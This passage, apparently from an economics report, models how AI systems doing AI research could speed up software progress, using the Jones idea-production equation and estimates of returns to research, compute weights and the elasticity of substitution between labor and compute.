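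The labor share has to include the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so total spending on chips could rise even as spending on experiments fell. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding inference rose 100-fold, but that figure leaves out salaries, and AI was taking over work from people during those months. Without salary data, nobody can tell whether total spending on labor rose relative to spending on experiments, which would be evidence that labor and experiments are substitutes.

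Even complete accounts would show only what companies believe. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't minimize its costs exactly, its spending reflects its own view of what another researcher or chip would add. A company that expected a compute bottleneck might buy chips years in advance.

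## How ideas accumulate when software improves its own researchers

A company that knew exactly how labor and compute combine still couldn't predict its progress over several years, because each discovery changes how hard the next one is, and each software improvement lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Most models of these two effects start from an equation by Charles Jones, the growth economist who proposed that σ is low in the short run and 1 in the long run.

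### The Jones equation

In the growth models of the early 1990s, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the amount of research, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate permanently. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that this prediction didn't fit the record of industrialized economies, and proposed a modified model that did. With software efficiency A as the technology and research effort R as the input, its central equation is

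dA/dt = θ A^φ R^λ

The left side is the rate of discovery, or how much efficiency rises per unit of time. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The parallelization exponent λ determines how much additional research effort raises the rate of discovery. At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the rate by 52%. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones. If it is negative, even small steps get harder because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

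Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = θ R^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

A positive β means each percentage gain takes more effort than the last, which can happen even when φ is positive. At φ = 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in efficiency doubles the absolute amount that the same researchers add each year but halves the percentage they add.

To find the steady growth rate, take logarithms of the last equation and differentiate with respect to time. The growth rate g_A itself then changes at the proportional rate

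λ g_R − β g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Growth is steady when this expression is zero, which gives

g_A = λ g_R / (1−φ)

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, research effort that grows 10% a year sustains efficiency growth of 12% a year. If effort stops growing, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate falls toward zero. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 17 months and the third takes two years.

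A single jump in research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose an AI company's efficiency normally grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, or about 2.7-fold, and its research effort suddenly increases tenfold. Its growth rate rises fourfold at once, then falls back toward 100%. The company ends up with about 16 times the efficiency it would otherwise have had.

How long the boost lasts depends on β. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, derives a formula for how long growth takes to return halfway to its steady rate. For the AI company, this takes about five months. For an economy growing at 2% a year with a steady rate of 1%, it takes 14 years if β = 3 and about 200 years if β = 0.2.

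Temporary boosts can thus account for most observed growth. In Jones's rough accounting, US income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1950. Population growth, the only permanent source of growth in the model, contributed 0.3 percentage points of that. The rising share of people working in research contributed about 0.7 points and rising education another 0.5, but neither can keep rising forever.

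### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The Jones equation allows β to be zero, in which case constant effort would produce constant growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) provide the main evidence against a β of zero in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity for various technologies by dividing each technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

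Bloom, Jones and colleagues usually estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of educated workers. This could mislead if the average talent of college graduates fell as more people went to college, so their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) repeats the calculations with wages that rise one percentage point a year faster. The table gives some of the results.

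| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Moore's Law | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, first measure | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 |
| Soybean yields, first measure | 1969–2009 | −6.3% | 5.5 |
| Cotton yields, first measure | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | 1.8 |
| Cotton yields, second measure | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 |

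Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β is far lower for chips because it measures how much harder research gets per unit of progress, and chips made enormous progress. At a continuous 35% a year, transistor density rises more than three-million-fold in 43 years. The effort per doubling rose only 18-fold, and dividing the logarithm of 18 by the logarithm of the gain in density gives a β of 0.19. Corn yields only roughly doubled over a similar period.

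All these values of β assume λ = 1. If λ were 0.6, every β would also be 40% lower, because the data determine only the ratio λ/β. This ratio, the return to research r, ranges from about 0.16 for corn to about 5 for chips. Such a wide range gives little guidance about AI software, which needs its own estimates.

Some economists had argued that β could still be zero because growing research effort was spread over more and more products, leaving the effort per product constant. Jones notes that the case studies were partly meant to test this idea. Bloom and colleagues found a positive β for individual products in nearly every case, so this spreading can't be the whole explanation.

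Researchers disagree less about the data than about how to interpret them. An OECD essay reviewing the debate finds considerable agreement that constant effort doesn't produce constant percentage gains, such as a doubling of corn yields every 20 years. It's less clear that percentages are the right measure, since a farmer who gains the same number of bushels every year might reasonably say that research is going as well as ever. For AI research, though, percentages are the natural measure, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, whatever the starting level.

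### Closing the loop

Jones thinks that making human researchers better can't replace adding more of them as a source of steady growth. Twenty years of education make a researcher more productive by some fixed factor, but giving later generations the same twenty years adds no further gain. Software is different because a company can improve its AI researchers repeatedly.

In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research, and labor is L = AK/c, where K is inference compute and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. If all chips are fixed, labor grows in proportion to A. Suppose that research effort then grows as A^s, where s depends on how labor and compute combine. Substituting this into the Jones equation shows that

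g_A is proportional to A^(λs−β)

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λs−β). Progress accelerates if λs is larger than β, which means that the extra research effort from one doubling outweighs the extra difficulty of the next. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, uses the same formula for the case where labor and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function.

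Whitfill and Wu derive the long-run conditions for each range of σ, with experiment compute fixed and measured in chip-hours.

| Elasticity of substitution | Long-run research effort | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Grows in proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | Grows as A^(1−a) | φ + (1−a)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 |

When σ is above 1, labor eventually becomes so plentiful that the compute term in the CES function no longer matters, and effort rises in proportion to labor. Under Cobb-Douglas, labor's exponent of 1−a weakens the feedback at every stage. When σ is below 1, effort levels off near its ceiling, and from then on the growth rate can rise only if discoveries make further percentage gains easier.

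Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, since it would let a fixed group of human researchers produce an explosion without any AI researchers. The case studies support them. A φ above 1 means a negative β, and the only negative β in the appendix is for the second measure for cotton.

Suppose that β = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. The next table shows what happens afterward.

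| How labor and compute combine | s | Change in growth rate per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor alone counts | 1 | +7% | 22 months |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 1/2 | 1/2 | −13% | 5 years |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 2/3 | 1/3 | −19% | 7.6 years |
| σ below 1, at the ceiling | 0 | −29% | 19 years |

A compute weight of two-thirds, close to Epoch AI's central estimate from company budgets, is enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. Even in the first row, growth accelerates gently, and efficiency has to rise about a thousandfold before the growth rate doubles. In the equation, efficiency still becomes infinite after about 45 months, but most of the progress would come in the last few months.

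Human researchers delay the acceleration. If AI systems supply half of the labor, doubling their number raises total labor by 50%, so the feedback is weaker. With the same parameters and labor as the only input, progress accelerates once AI systems supply more than five-sixths of the labor. Below that share, growth slows even though the long-run condition for an explosion holds. A company whose progress slowed after it began using AI researchers therefore couldn't conclude that the feedback was too weak for an eventual explosion.

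A loop that is too weak to cause an explosion can still speed up growth if the company keeps buying chips. Suppose that compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers grow at the same rate, and that a = 2/3. Efficiency then grows twice as fast as compute, compared with 1.2 times as fast without the feedback from software to labor. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit research, and long-run efficiency growth falls back to 1.2 times the growth rate of compute.

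### When software also makes experiments cheaper

All these conditions assume that better software gives the company more AI researchers but not more experiments. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too.

Suppose that efficiency multiplies both inputs by the same factor. Research effort is then F(AE, AK/c), where F is the CES function. Because F has constant returns to scale, multiplying both inputs by A multiplies effort by A:

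F(AE, AK/c) = A × F(E, K/c)

When chips are fixed, the second factor is constant, so effort grows in proportion to A and the condition for an explosion is again φ + λ > 1. The elasticity of substitution no longer matters because the ratio of labor to experiments never changes. Under this condition, even Leontief research, which allows no substitution, would accelerate. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the growth rate rises 7% each time A doubles, for any σ and any compute weight.

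This result does not make compute bottlenecks irrelevant, because it depends on what the modeler means by β. Suppose someone estimated β = 0.5 from past data, using Cobb-Douglas and measuring experiment compute in chip-hours. Software was improving during those years, so researchers got more experiments out of each chip-hour, which made ideas look easier to find in the estimate. To add A to the compute input, the modeler has to take this benefit out of φ. That raises β by aλ, from 0.5 to 0.9 at a = 2/3, and the growth rate then falls 19% per doubling, exactly as before. Under Cobb-Douglas, the two versions are the same equation. Anyone who adds cheaper experiments to the model but keeps the old β counts their benefit twice.

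When cognitive labor and compute are complements, the two versions differ because reducing the compute needed per experiment raises the limit that compute places on research, which would otherwise stay fixed. But the modeler still needs a β that excludes the benefit of past reductions in compute per experiment, and that β is larger than one estimated from raw chip-hours.

The gains may also reach experiments only in part, since a method that makes models cheaper to run doesn't always make them cheaper to train. If efficiency multiplies labor by A and experiments by only A^δ, with δ below 1, experiments become the scarcer input. When σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as experiments do, so the condition becomes

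φ + δλ > 1

At β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, δ must exceed five-sixths, which means that a change that gives the company ten times as many AI researchers must also give it at least 6.8 times as many experiments. If it gives only five times as many experiments, the growth rate eventually falls about 5% per doubling. Under Cobb-Douglas with a = 2/3, the requirement is slightly lower, at 5.6 times as many.

A similar result holds if cheaper experiments and cheaper AI researchers come from separate lines of research, each with its own β. If both βs are positive and σ is below 1, the condition has to hold for the line in which ideas get harder to find more quickly. A company with excellent prospects for making inference cheaper could still slow down if it had nearly run out of ways to make experiments cheaper.

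The assumption that software multiplies both inputs fits some research well. A company might try small changes to a model's design on test models of fixed capability, which take less compute to train as methods improve. Experiments that mostly run trained models, for instance to produce and check data, benefit from the same improvements in inference efficiency as the AI researchers do.

In the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, each experiment has to stay close to the size of the company's best AI model, so better algorithms don't raise the number of experiments. This version corresponds to δ = 0, and if σ is below 1, an explosion again requires φ > 1.

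If the company holds the effective size of its best model constant, δ moves back toward 1. Once it has enough AI researchers, it could use the accumulated gains to train a much better model. This works only while the company can keep learning from models of the old size.

### Acceleration that fades

When σ is below 1 and software doesn't make experiments cheaper, the long-run condition rules out an explosion for any positive β. But the long run may begin only after a great deal of progress. At any given moment, s is the output elasticity of labor, so progress accelerates whenever

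λ × labor's output elasticity > β

Labor's elasticity starts at 1−a and falls toward zero as the number of AI researchers grows. If λ(1−a) is greater than β, the company's progress accelerates for a while, then slows.

With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, a company would accelerate only if labor's elasticity exceeded five-sixths, so a company with a = 0.5 never would. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly, with β = 0.2, an elasticity above one-third is enough. The next table shows the result for a = 0.5, assuming AI systems do all the research and labor starts at today's amount.

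| ρ | σ | Efficiency gain when progress is fastest | Fastest growth rate, relative to the start | Efficiency gain when growth is back to its starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7-fold | 1.09 | 37-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32-fold | 1.19 | about 1,400-fold |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024-fold | 1.40 | about 1.9 million-fold |
| 0 | 1 | no peak | no limit | never |

(The gains in the third column equal the ceilings on research effort for the same values of ρ, but only because β is exactly a third of λ.)

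A company couldn't easily tell from the early acceleration which row it was in. After an eightfold gain in efficiency, its growth rate would be 23% above the starting rate under Cobb-Douglas and 19% above it at ρ = −0.1. At ρ = −0.4, it would be 8% above the starting rate and already past its peak. Ordinary quarterly variation could hide all these differences.

The table assumes that labor doesn't jump when AI systems take over. If labor jumped 900-fold, as in Forethought's interview scenario, research at ρ = −0.4 would immediately become about 2.6 times as fast. Labor's elasticity would then be only 0.06, so growth would slow from then on. A large initial speedup leaves much less room for later acceleration, and a model with complements can produce both only if σ is very close to 1.

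Acceleration can also fade because the software approaches a limit on what the chips can do. Eth and Davidson argue that such a limit must exist because a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different algorithms. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this by lowering the return to research by a constant amount with every doubling of software, until it reaches zero at the limit. The return, which already includes the effect of fixed experiment compute, starts at a central value of 1.2. One-sixth of the way to the limit, it falls below 1 and progress starts to slow. If the limit were 40 doublings away, growth would peak only about 15% above its rate just after full automation. In the same model, full automation makes software progress eight times as fast at the median, so nearly all of the speedup in this case comes from automation's initial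 effect.

Progress can be fast even if it never accelerates. Eth and Davidson consider a case where labor is the only input, there is no penalty for crowding, r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet the first five take less than ten months and bring a 32-fold gain. They estimate, very roughly, that software and hardware together now bring a comparable gain in a year. If r = 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days, the first year brings about five years of progress at today's pace, the second about one and a half, and the third about one.

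Eth and Davidson call both cases a "fizzle" because growth slows from the start. But people in the second case would see five years of progress in one, more than they would see in a case that technically counts as an explosion but begins slowly. In one such explosion, with β = 0.5, λ = 0.6, labor as the only input and a first doubling of three months, efficiency rises about 20-fold in the first year, compared with about a billion-fold in Eth and Davidson's fast fizzle.

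### Why the elasticity can't settle the question

Even an accurate estimate of σ contains no information about β or about how many more experiments next year's software will allow, so the same σ is compatible with very different futures.

Suppose a company has σ = 0.71, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. If better software makes experiments cheaper at the same rate as it makes AI researchers cheaper, the growth rate of software efficiency rises 7% each time efficiency doubles. If experiments have to stay near the frontier, the growth rate eventually falls 29% per doubling. A second company with the same λ but σ = 2 might still see its growth rate fall 13% per doubling because its β is 0.8.

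Epoch AI argues that an elasticity of 0.7 would stall a software explosion before a tenfold gain in efficiency. That conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that better software does little to reduce the compute experiments need. Evidence from manufacturing can't support this assumption, because a washing machine factory doesn't use washing machines to design the next model, and making a better one doesn't give the factory more production equipment.

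The value of σ matters again whenever software improves the two inputs at different rates. If the compute needed for experiments falls more slowly than the compute needed to run AI researchers, σ determines how much the lag holds back research. A company could measure the lag by tracking each year how much compute it needs to get equally reliable answers from a fixed set of old experiments, and how much its AI researchers need to complete a fixed set of research tasks. This comparison would miss an important source of demand for compute, because the questions that matter next year may require larger experiments.

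## Estimating research production functions from data

The forecasts in the previous sections depend on a few exponents: λ for crowding, β for how fast ideas get harder to find, and *a* for the weight on compute. Economists were measuring exponents like these long before anyone asked about AI researchers, and the newer estimates for software share many of the earlier estimates' problems.

### Research spending, patents and productivity

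Zvi Griliches set out the standard approach in a 1979 paper, *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, which treats knowledge as an input to production alongside labor and capital. A firm's stock of knowledge is the sum of its past research spending, with older spending written off, often at 15% a year. Economists regress the log of the firm's output on the logs of its labor, capital and knowledge stock. In a survey of such studies, Bronwyn Hall, Jacques Mairesse and Pierre Mohnen found elasticities for the knowledge stock between about 0.01 and 0.25, centered near 0.08. At 0.08, doubling the stock raises output by about 6%.

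This elasticity is closely related to the return to research, r. If λ = 1, solving the Jones equation shows that A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research. After a long enough period, A is roughly proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, which is r. The figures for single firms are low partly because they include only what a firm gains from its own research, and leave out what the firm, its rivals and universities gain from each other's discoveries.

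Simultaneity can bias the estimate upward, because a firm whose sales are growing has more money to spend on research. Poor output measures tend to bias it downward, as Griliches stressed. Economists usually measure output as sales divided by a price index, and if the index misses improvements in quality, research that makes a product better hardly shows up. Economists also mostly guess the write-off rate and the delay before research raises output.

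Other economists count patents to avoid having to measure productivity. They regress the log of a firm's patent applications in a year on the log of its research spending in that year and earlier years. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* lists estimated elasticities from several such studies of the United States, which range from 0.12 to 0.56 and are mostly below 0.35. Since both sides of the regression are yearly flows, the elasticity is closer to λ than to r. At an elasticity of 0.3, doubling research spending brings 23% more patents.

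Patents vary enormously in value, and a change in patent law can alter the count even when research hasn't changed. The delay between research spending and patents is also hard to estimate, because firms change their research budgets so gradually that researchers can barely distinguish the effect of this year's spending from that of last year's.

In 1998, Bruno Crépon, Emmanuel Duguet and Jacques Mairesse combined the two approaches in a system of equations for French manufacturing firms. The first equations explain which firms do research and how much. The next regresses innovation, measured by patents or by the share of sales from new products, on research per employee. The last regresses output per employee on innovation, physical capital and staff skills. Estimating the equations together lets economists correct for simultaneity and for the large share of firms, more than half, that report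 no research. Later studies that used this system in Europe mostly found that 1% more innovative sales per employee goes with roughly 0.1% higher productivity. The correction relies on variables that affect research but don't affect productivity directly, such as market share, and critics can reasonably doubt that any such variable exists. Most of these studies also use a single survey, so they compare research and its results in the same few years.

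### Estimates for whole countries

Studies of countries come closer to the Jones equation. They regress the log of a country's new patents on the log of its research workforce, which gives λ, and on the log of its existing stock of ideas, which gives φ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* tabulates Porter and Stern's estimates for OECD countries, which range from 0.20 to 0.85 for λ and from 0.02 to 1.19 for φ.

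The regression can mechanically produce the upper values of φ, which would mean that ideas don't get harder to find. If a country's patent stock grows by a steady 5% a year, new patents are always the same fraction of the stock. The log of new patents then rises one for one with the log of the stock, which suggests φ = 1 whether or not old patents help researchers find new ones. Spillovers also complicate the estimate, because researchers in one country build on ideas from all the others.

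*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) summarizes two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira. The one on φ found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, so φ is somewhat below 1. The one on λ found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, so λ is well below 1. Pooling many studies averages out their random errors, but it can't remove a bias that most of them share.

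Estimates of r are much lower when they use productivity instead of patents. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* takes φ = 0.5 and a labor exponent of 0.4 as typical of the older literature, which would make r about 0.8. Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.25 for the US economy. The gap is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the thousandth patent in a field may not raise productivity by the same percentage as the tenth.

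The American figure is imprecise. Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the Jones equation with random shocks to data from Bloom and colleagues, the main evidence that ideas get harder to find. Research input and productivity rose together from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data give about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations would. The best fit was λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of 0.8 and 2.5. In six of 100 refits to resampled data, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. The test couldn't reject a λ of zero.

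Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove US productivity growth must have reasons from outside this dataset. There are good reasons to believe it, since productivity doesn't improve without anybody working on it. Assuming λ = 1 for this reason gives a fairly precise estimate of r from the data but no information about crowding.

### Adding compute to the regression

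None of these studies separates cognitive labor from compute. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson separated the two in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, using 96 image classification results and 40 object detection results from computer vision models published from 2012 to 2021.

To measure progress, they converted accuracy into odds. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% raises the odds of a correct answer from 4 to 9, a 2.25-fold improvement. They compared each model with the baselines researchers were using at the time. They then expressed the improvement in log units and regressed the log of that figure on the logs of the model's training compute and the team's human capital. To measure human capital, they trained a neural network to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' records.

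The regression compares teams that published in the same year and could draw on the same earlier work, so it can estimate the exponents on compute and labor without a value for φ.

| Task | Exponent on compute | Exponent on human capital |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Object detection | about 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Both together | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 |

In the pooled estimates, λ, the sum of the two exponents, is between 0.42 and 0.47, so doubling both inputs speeds up progress by 34% to 39%. Compute's share of that sum, the compute weight *a*, is 0.34 to 0.37. Equipment's share of spending in US academic science is far lower, below 20% in almost every field.

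These estimates assume Cobb-Douglas, so the study also tested that assumption with a translog function, which adds the squared difference between the log of human capital and the log of compute to the regression. The coefficient on this term is zero under Cobb-Douglas and negative if labor and compute are complements, because teams with a lopsided mix then do worse than Cobb-Douglas predicts. The estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1. But the translog function approximates CES well only when σ is near 1 and the mix isn't extreme. The result supports Cobb-Douglas for the teams in the sample but doesn't show what would happen with a thousand times the labor.

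A more basic problem is that the compute input covers only the final training run, not the trial runs before it, so it measures training compute T rather than experiment compute E. A larger training run makes a model more accurate even if its designers had no new ideas, so some of the measured effect of compute probably comes from scale rather than research. Simultaneity may also bias the estimate if the teams with the most promising ideas got the most chips.

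*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* estimates *a* more simply, from payroll's share of value added. In US research and development organizations that share is about 80%, which implies a compute weight of 0.20. The study used this value, without fitting it to AI data, to predict AI papers, patents and benchmark results, and to explain why computing resources doubled about every two years while papers and patents doubled only every ten. The predictions track the data fairly well, but almost any two series that grow for decades will look closely related. Ordinary research organizations also spend their money very differently from AI companies, where compute probably takes most of the research budget.

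### Inferring the return from growth rates

Most estimates for software don't separate λ from β. They infer only the ratio r, from how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. When growth is steady, the Jones equation implies that

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

If efficiency doubles every 9 months and research effort every 13, r is 13/9, or about 1.4.

The shortcut fails when growth isn't steady. If a field has the same number of researchers for ten years, efficiency keeps rising, though more and more slowly. But the input doesn't grow, so the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is infinite whatever the true value of r.

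The chess program Stockfish is a real case of this. Its software efficiency grew about 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, while the number of tests that its developers ran grew 23% a year. The ratio is 2.4. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency, enough to fit the whole equation, and got λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83. With these exponents and growth rates, the pace of progress would have been falling by about 17% a year, so the condition for using the ratio didn't hold. (Growth was uneven in another way too, because efficiency jumped in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network.)

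For other kinds of software, researchers usually have only one average growth rate. Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian methods to combine each rate with a count of the people publishing in the field, and Ho and Whitfill did the same for language models. The table gives the results. The interval for chess comes from its standard error, and the last column shows the return with chips fixed if compute has a weight of two-thirds.

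| Field | Research input | r | 90% interval | Return with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | – |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 0.48 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 0.53 |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | all above 1 | 0.63 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | – |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | – |

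The chess estimate of r isn't comparable with the others because it measures the returns to more experiments (tests of code changes), while the others measure the returns to more researchers. The reinforcement learning estimate differs too, because it measures savings in training data rather than compute.

The intervals are probably too narrow. Before looking at the computer vision data, Erdil and colleagues allowed r to range from about 0.03 to 38. A single growth rate narrowed this range to 0.82–2.42 because they had chosen starting assumptions that made steady exponential growth the typical case. The central estimate is almost identical to the simple ratio, 1.45. If computer vision was slowing down as Stockfish was, the estimate is too high.

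The choice of input matters at least as much. The estimate for computer vision implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. That is believable if the count includes only deep learning, which hardly existed in 2012. A broader count of people whose work contributed to the field would have grown more slowly. If it had grown by 30% a year, the simple ratio would be 3.5.

The growth rate of efficiency is also uncertain. In their analysis for Forethought, Eth and Davidson use estimates like these to judge that r is probably above 1. They cite a doubling time of 8 months for the training efficiency of language models, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That range alone changes r almost threefold. They also point out that the computer vision data measure the compute needed to train models, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to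 run each one.

In October 2026, Tadepalli estimated the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, and learning everything else would remove 24%.

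### Correcting the return for fixed compute

With chips fixed, Cobb-Douglas research accelerates only if (1−a)λ exceeds β. Ho and Whitfill therefore multiply r by labor's weight before comparing it with 1:

(1−a) × r

If *a* is near two-thirds, their central estimate from company spending, every estimate shrinks to a third of its value. The estimates for all three of their AI fields are then below 1, and even the upper end of the interval for computer vision falls to 0.8.

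Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate that avoids counting papers. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. Weighting these by two-thirds and one-third gives growth in research effort of about 1.15. Efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is about 0.96, and with chips fixed the return is 0.32. This calculation leaves out what OpenAI learned from outsiders. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

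For the estimates based on papers, dividing by three may not reduce them enough. Ho and Whitfill treat the number of papers as a measure of total research effort, including compute. If the count measures only people, the past growth of compute also belongs in the denominator. The correct multiplier is then the share of past growth in research effort that came from labor. In the OpenAI figures, that share is about a quarter, which would reduce the 1.89 for language models to about 0.46.

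However, the result depends heavily on *a*. With the weight of about 0.35 from the computer vision regressions, the return would be 0.94 for computer vision and 1.23 for language models. Two-thirds suits AI companies better because it comes from their own spending. But it averages over everything they do, and Cobb-Douglas assumes it would stay the same once labor became almost free. If labor and compute are complements, as Whitfill and Wu's estimate with near-frontier experiments suggests, compute's weight would rise and the return would fall further.

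### Experiments and surveys

The main problem is that companies choose their inputs for reasons connected with the results they expect, and more data of the same kind won't solve it. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that changes the input but affects the result in no other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish and didn't find a convincing one. Helmers and Overman (2017) had more success studying other sciences. They found that when Britain built the Diamond Light Source, a large X-ray facility, scientists nearby began to publish more than those elsewhere in the country. A study of AI researchers who suddenly gained or lost access to a large computing cluster could work the same way.

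Like Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets to research teams at random, so that a team's budget is unrelated to how promising its ideas are.

The compute budgets would have to differ a great deal. Suppose that the exponent on compute is 0.145, the lower pooled estimate for computer vision, and that results typically vary between teams by a factor of about 1.6 for other reasons. A trial would then need about 100 teams in each group to reliably detect the effect of four times the compute, but only nine in each group to detect the effect of a hundred times the compute. Estimating σ is harder because the trial must also vary labor and measure how the effect of one input depends on the amount of the other.

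A trial with small budgets can mislead if the best ideas only work at large scale. Ho and Whitfill therefore also want scaling experiments, which test whether methods that help small models still help big ones. Testing this at the frontier would require enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it. Their third proposal is to separate the gains from better training data from those due to better algorithms, for example by training old designs on new data. If most of the progress came from data, they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely.

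Surveys are much cheaper. An interviewer could ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the compute, with twice the staff, and with both doubled. The speedup from doubling both gives λ. Under Cobb-Douglas, this joint speedup equals the product of the two separate ones. If the inputs are complements, it is larger, because each input is worth more when the other grows too.

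Doubling is too small a change for this test, however. With a = 2/3 and λ = 0.5, doubling both inputs makes progress 1.41 times as fast. The speedups managers give for doubling each input separately should multiply to 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas and to 1.38 if ρ = −0.4, and no manager can guess that precisely. If the interviewer asks about tenfold increases instead, the joint speedup is 3.2-fold, and the separate speedups multiply to 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas but only 2.5 if ρ = −0.4. Managers might be able to tell these cases apart, although fewer of them will have seen a team grow tenfold while its compute stayed the same.

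Companies already have some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. For now, Cunningham and colleagues rely on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They estimate that since coding agents appeared, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9%. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration would require 15% per point.

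## What AI research is taken to produce

The 9% and the 15% are gains per point on a capability index, whereas the returns for chess programs and language models are measured in doublings of efficiency. The two can't be compared directly, because every exponent in a research production function is specific to one measure of output. Modelers have used papers, code, training efficiency, inference efficiency, effective compute, capability indexes and the length of the tasks AI can complete. These measures have grown at very different rates.

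### Papers and code

Papers and patents are easy to count, and the counts go back decades. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* reports that these counts double every ten years, while computing resources double every two. Benchmark results double every two and a half to three years, as does an index that the study built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets. If compute had been the only input that grew, its exponent would be 0.2 with output measured by papers and 0.67 to 0.8 with output measured by benchmarks. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark data start later, and patents have also grown faster since 2012. A count of papers also gives the transformer the same weight as a method that saves 1% of compute, and it leaves out whatever companies keep secret.

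Code is easier to track inside a company, but it is only an intermediate output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, activity rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, which implies an elasticity of releases with respect to coding activity of about 0.25. If the same relation held for Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, the company's finished work would have risen about 1.7-fold. Releasing software is different from doing AI research, so this estimate only illustrates how much less finished work can grow than code.

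Tests only partly solve the problem. According to METR's *Notes* (2026), software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

### Loss, capability scores and task length

Most models of AI research use software efficiency as the output. To measure it, researchers must choose a fixed level of performance, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest GPT-2's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

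Loss can also serve as an output measure in its own right. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use it as a common measure, and published OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to those figures, in which loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since February 2026.

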